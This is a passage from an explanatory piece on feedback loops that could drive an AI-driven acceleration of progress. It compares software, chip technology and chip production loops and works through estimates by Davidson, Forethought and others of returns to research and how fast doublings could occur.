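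| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress speeds up | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | Trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip makers and their equipment suppliers | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | Millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

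The slower loops are more likely to sustain a speed-up. Returns in chip technology have been far above 1, although part of that came from spending on things other than research. Chip production can keep growing without any discoveries, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. Output therefore grows exponentially, and any improvement in the robots makes it grow faster. Scarce raw materials would slow this growth, but Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

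Physical work slows these loops. A company can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but at recent growth rates it takes about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Factories take years to build, and robots would have to do a much wider range of jobs than software researchers do. Any job that still needed people could slow the rest, as slow human tasks have done in the wider economy.

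Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of different feedback loops add up, including a loop in which better AI earns money that buys more chips. If a software loop had 60% of the strength needed to sustain an acceleration on its own, and the loop through revenue and chips had 50%, the two together could sustain one.

Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. If software alone isn't enough, they expect the explosion to start slowly, perhaps no faster than AI progress between 2020 and 2024. In another scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows until better chips arrive.

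### The case for a runaway and the case for fading gains

The case for a runaway within software depends on the value of r when the number of chips is fixed. If r is near 2, the top of Forethought's adjusted range, and λ is 0.5, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in about five months, given a first doubling of one month. Davidson and colleagues estimate that there may be room for a trillionfold gain in total. A factor of about 100,000 in that estimate comes from assuming that AI could learn as efficiently as a person does, and they are very unsure about the rest.

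The equation is least reliable where it predicts the fastest growth, and the main obstacle to this fast version is training time. Five months is less time than two training runs now take. Companies would have to make AI more than 30 times as efficient with each run, shorten training drastically, or find most of the gains without training.

The case for fading gains depends on how much software can improve without more computing power. If it improves by the 9% a year left after removing the effects of scale, r is about 0.1 and the second doubling would take more than 20 times as long as the first, so progress would practically stop until new chips arrived.

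The speed-up could also fade more gradually. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. That would be far more than software improves in a year today, and it would happen when AI could already do all the research.

Most estimates of r for AI software lie between 1 and 2 before accounting for a fixed supply of chips, and probably closer to 1 afterwards. At these values, progress in the first year or two would depend more on how much faster research became when AI took it over than on whether r was slightly above or below the threshold.
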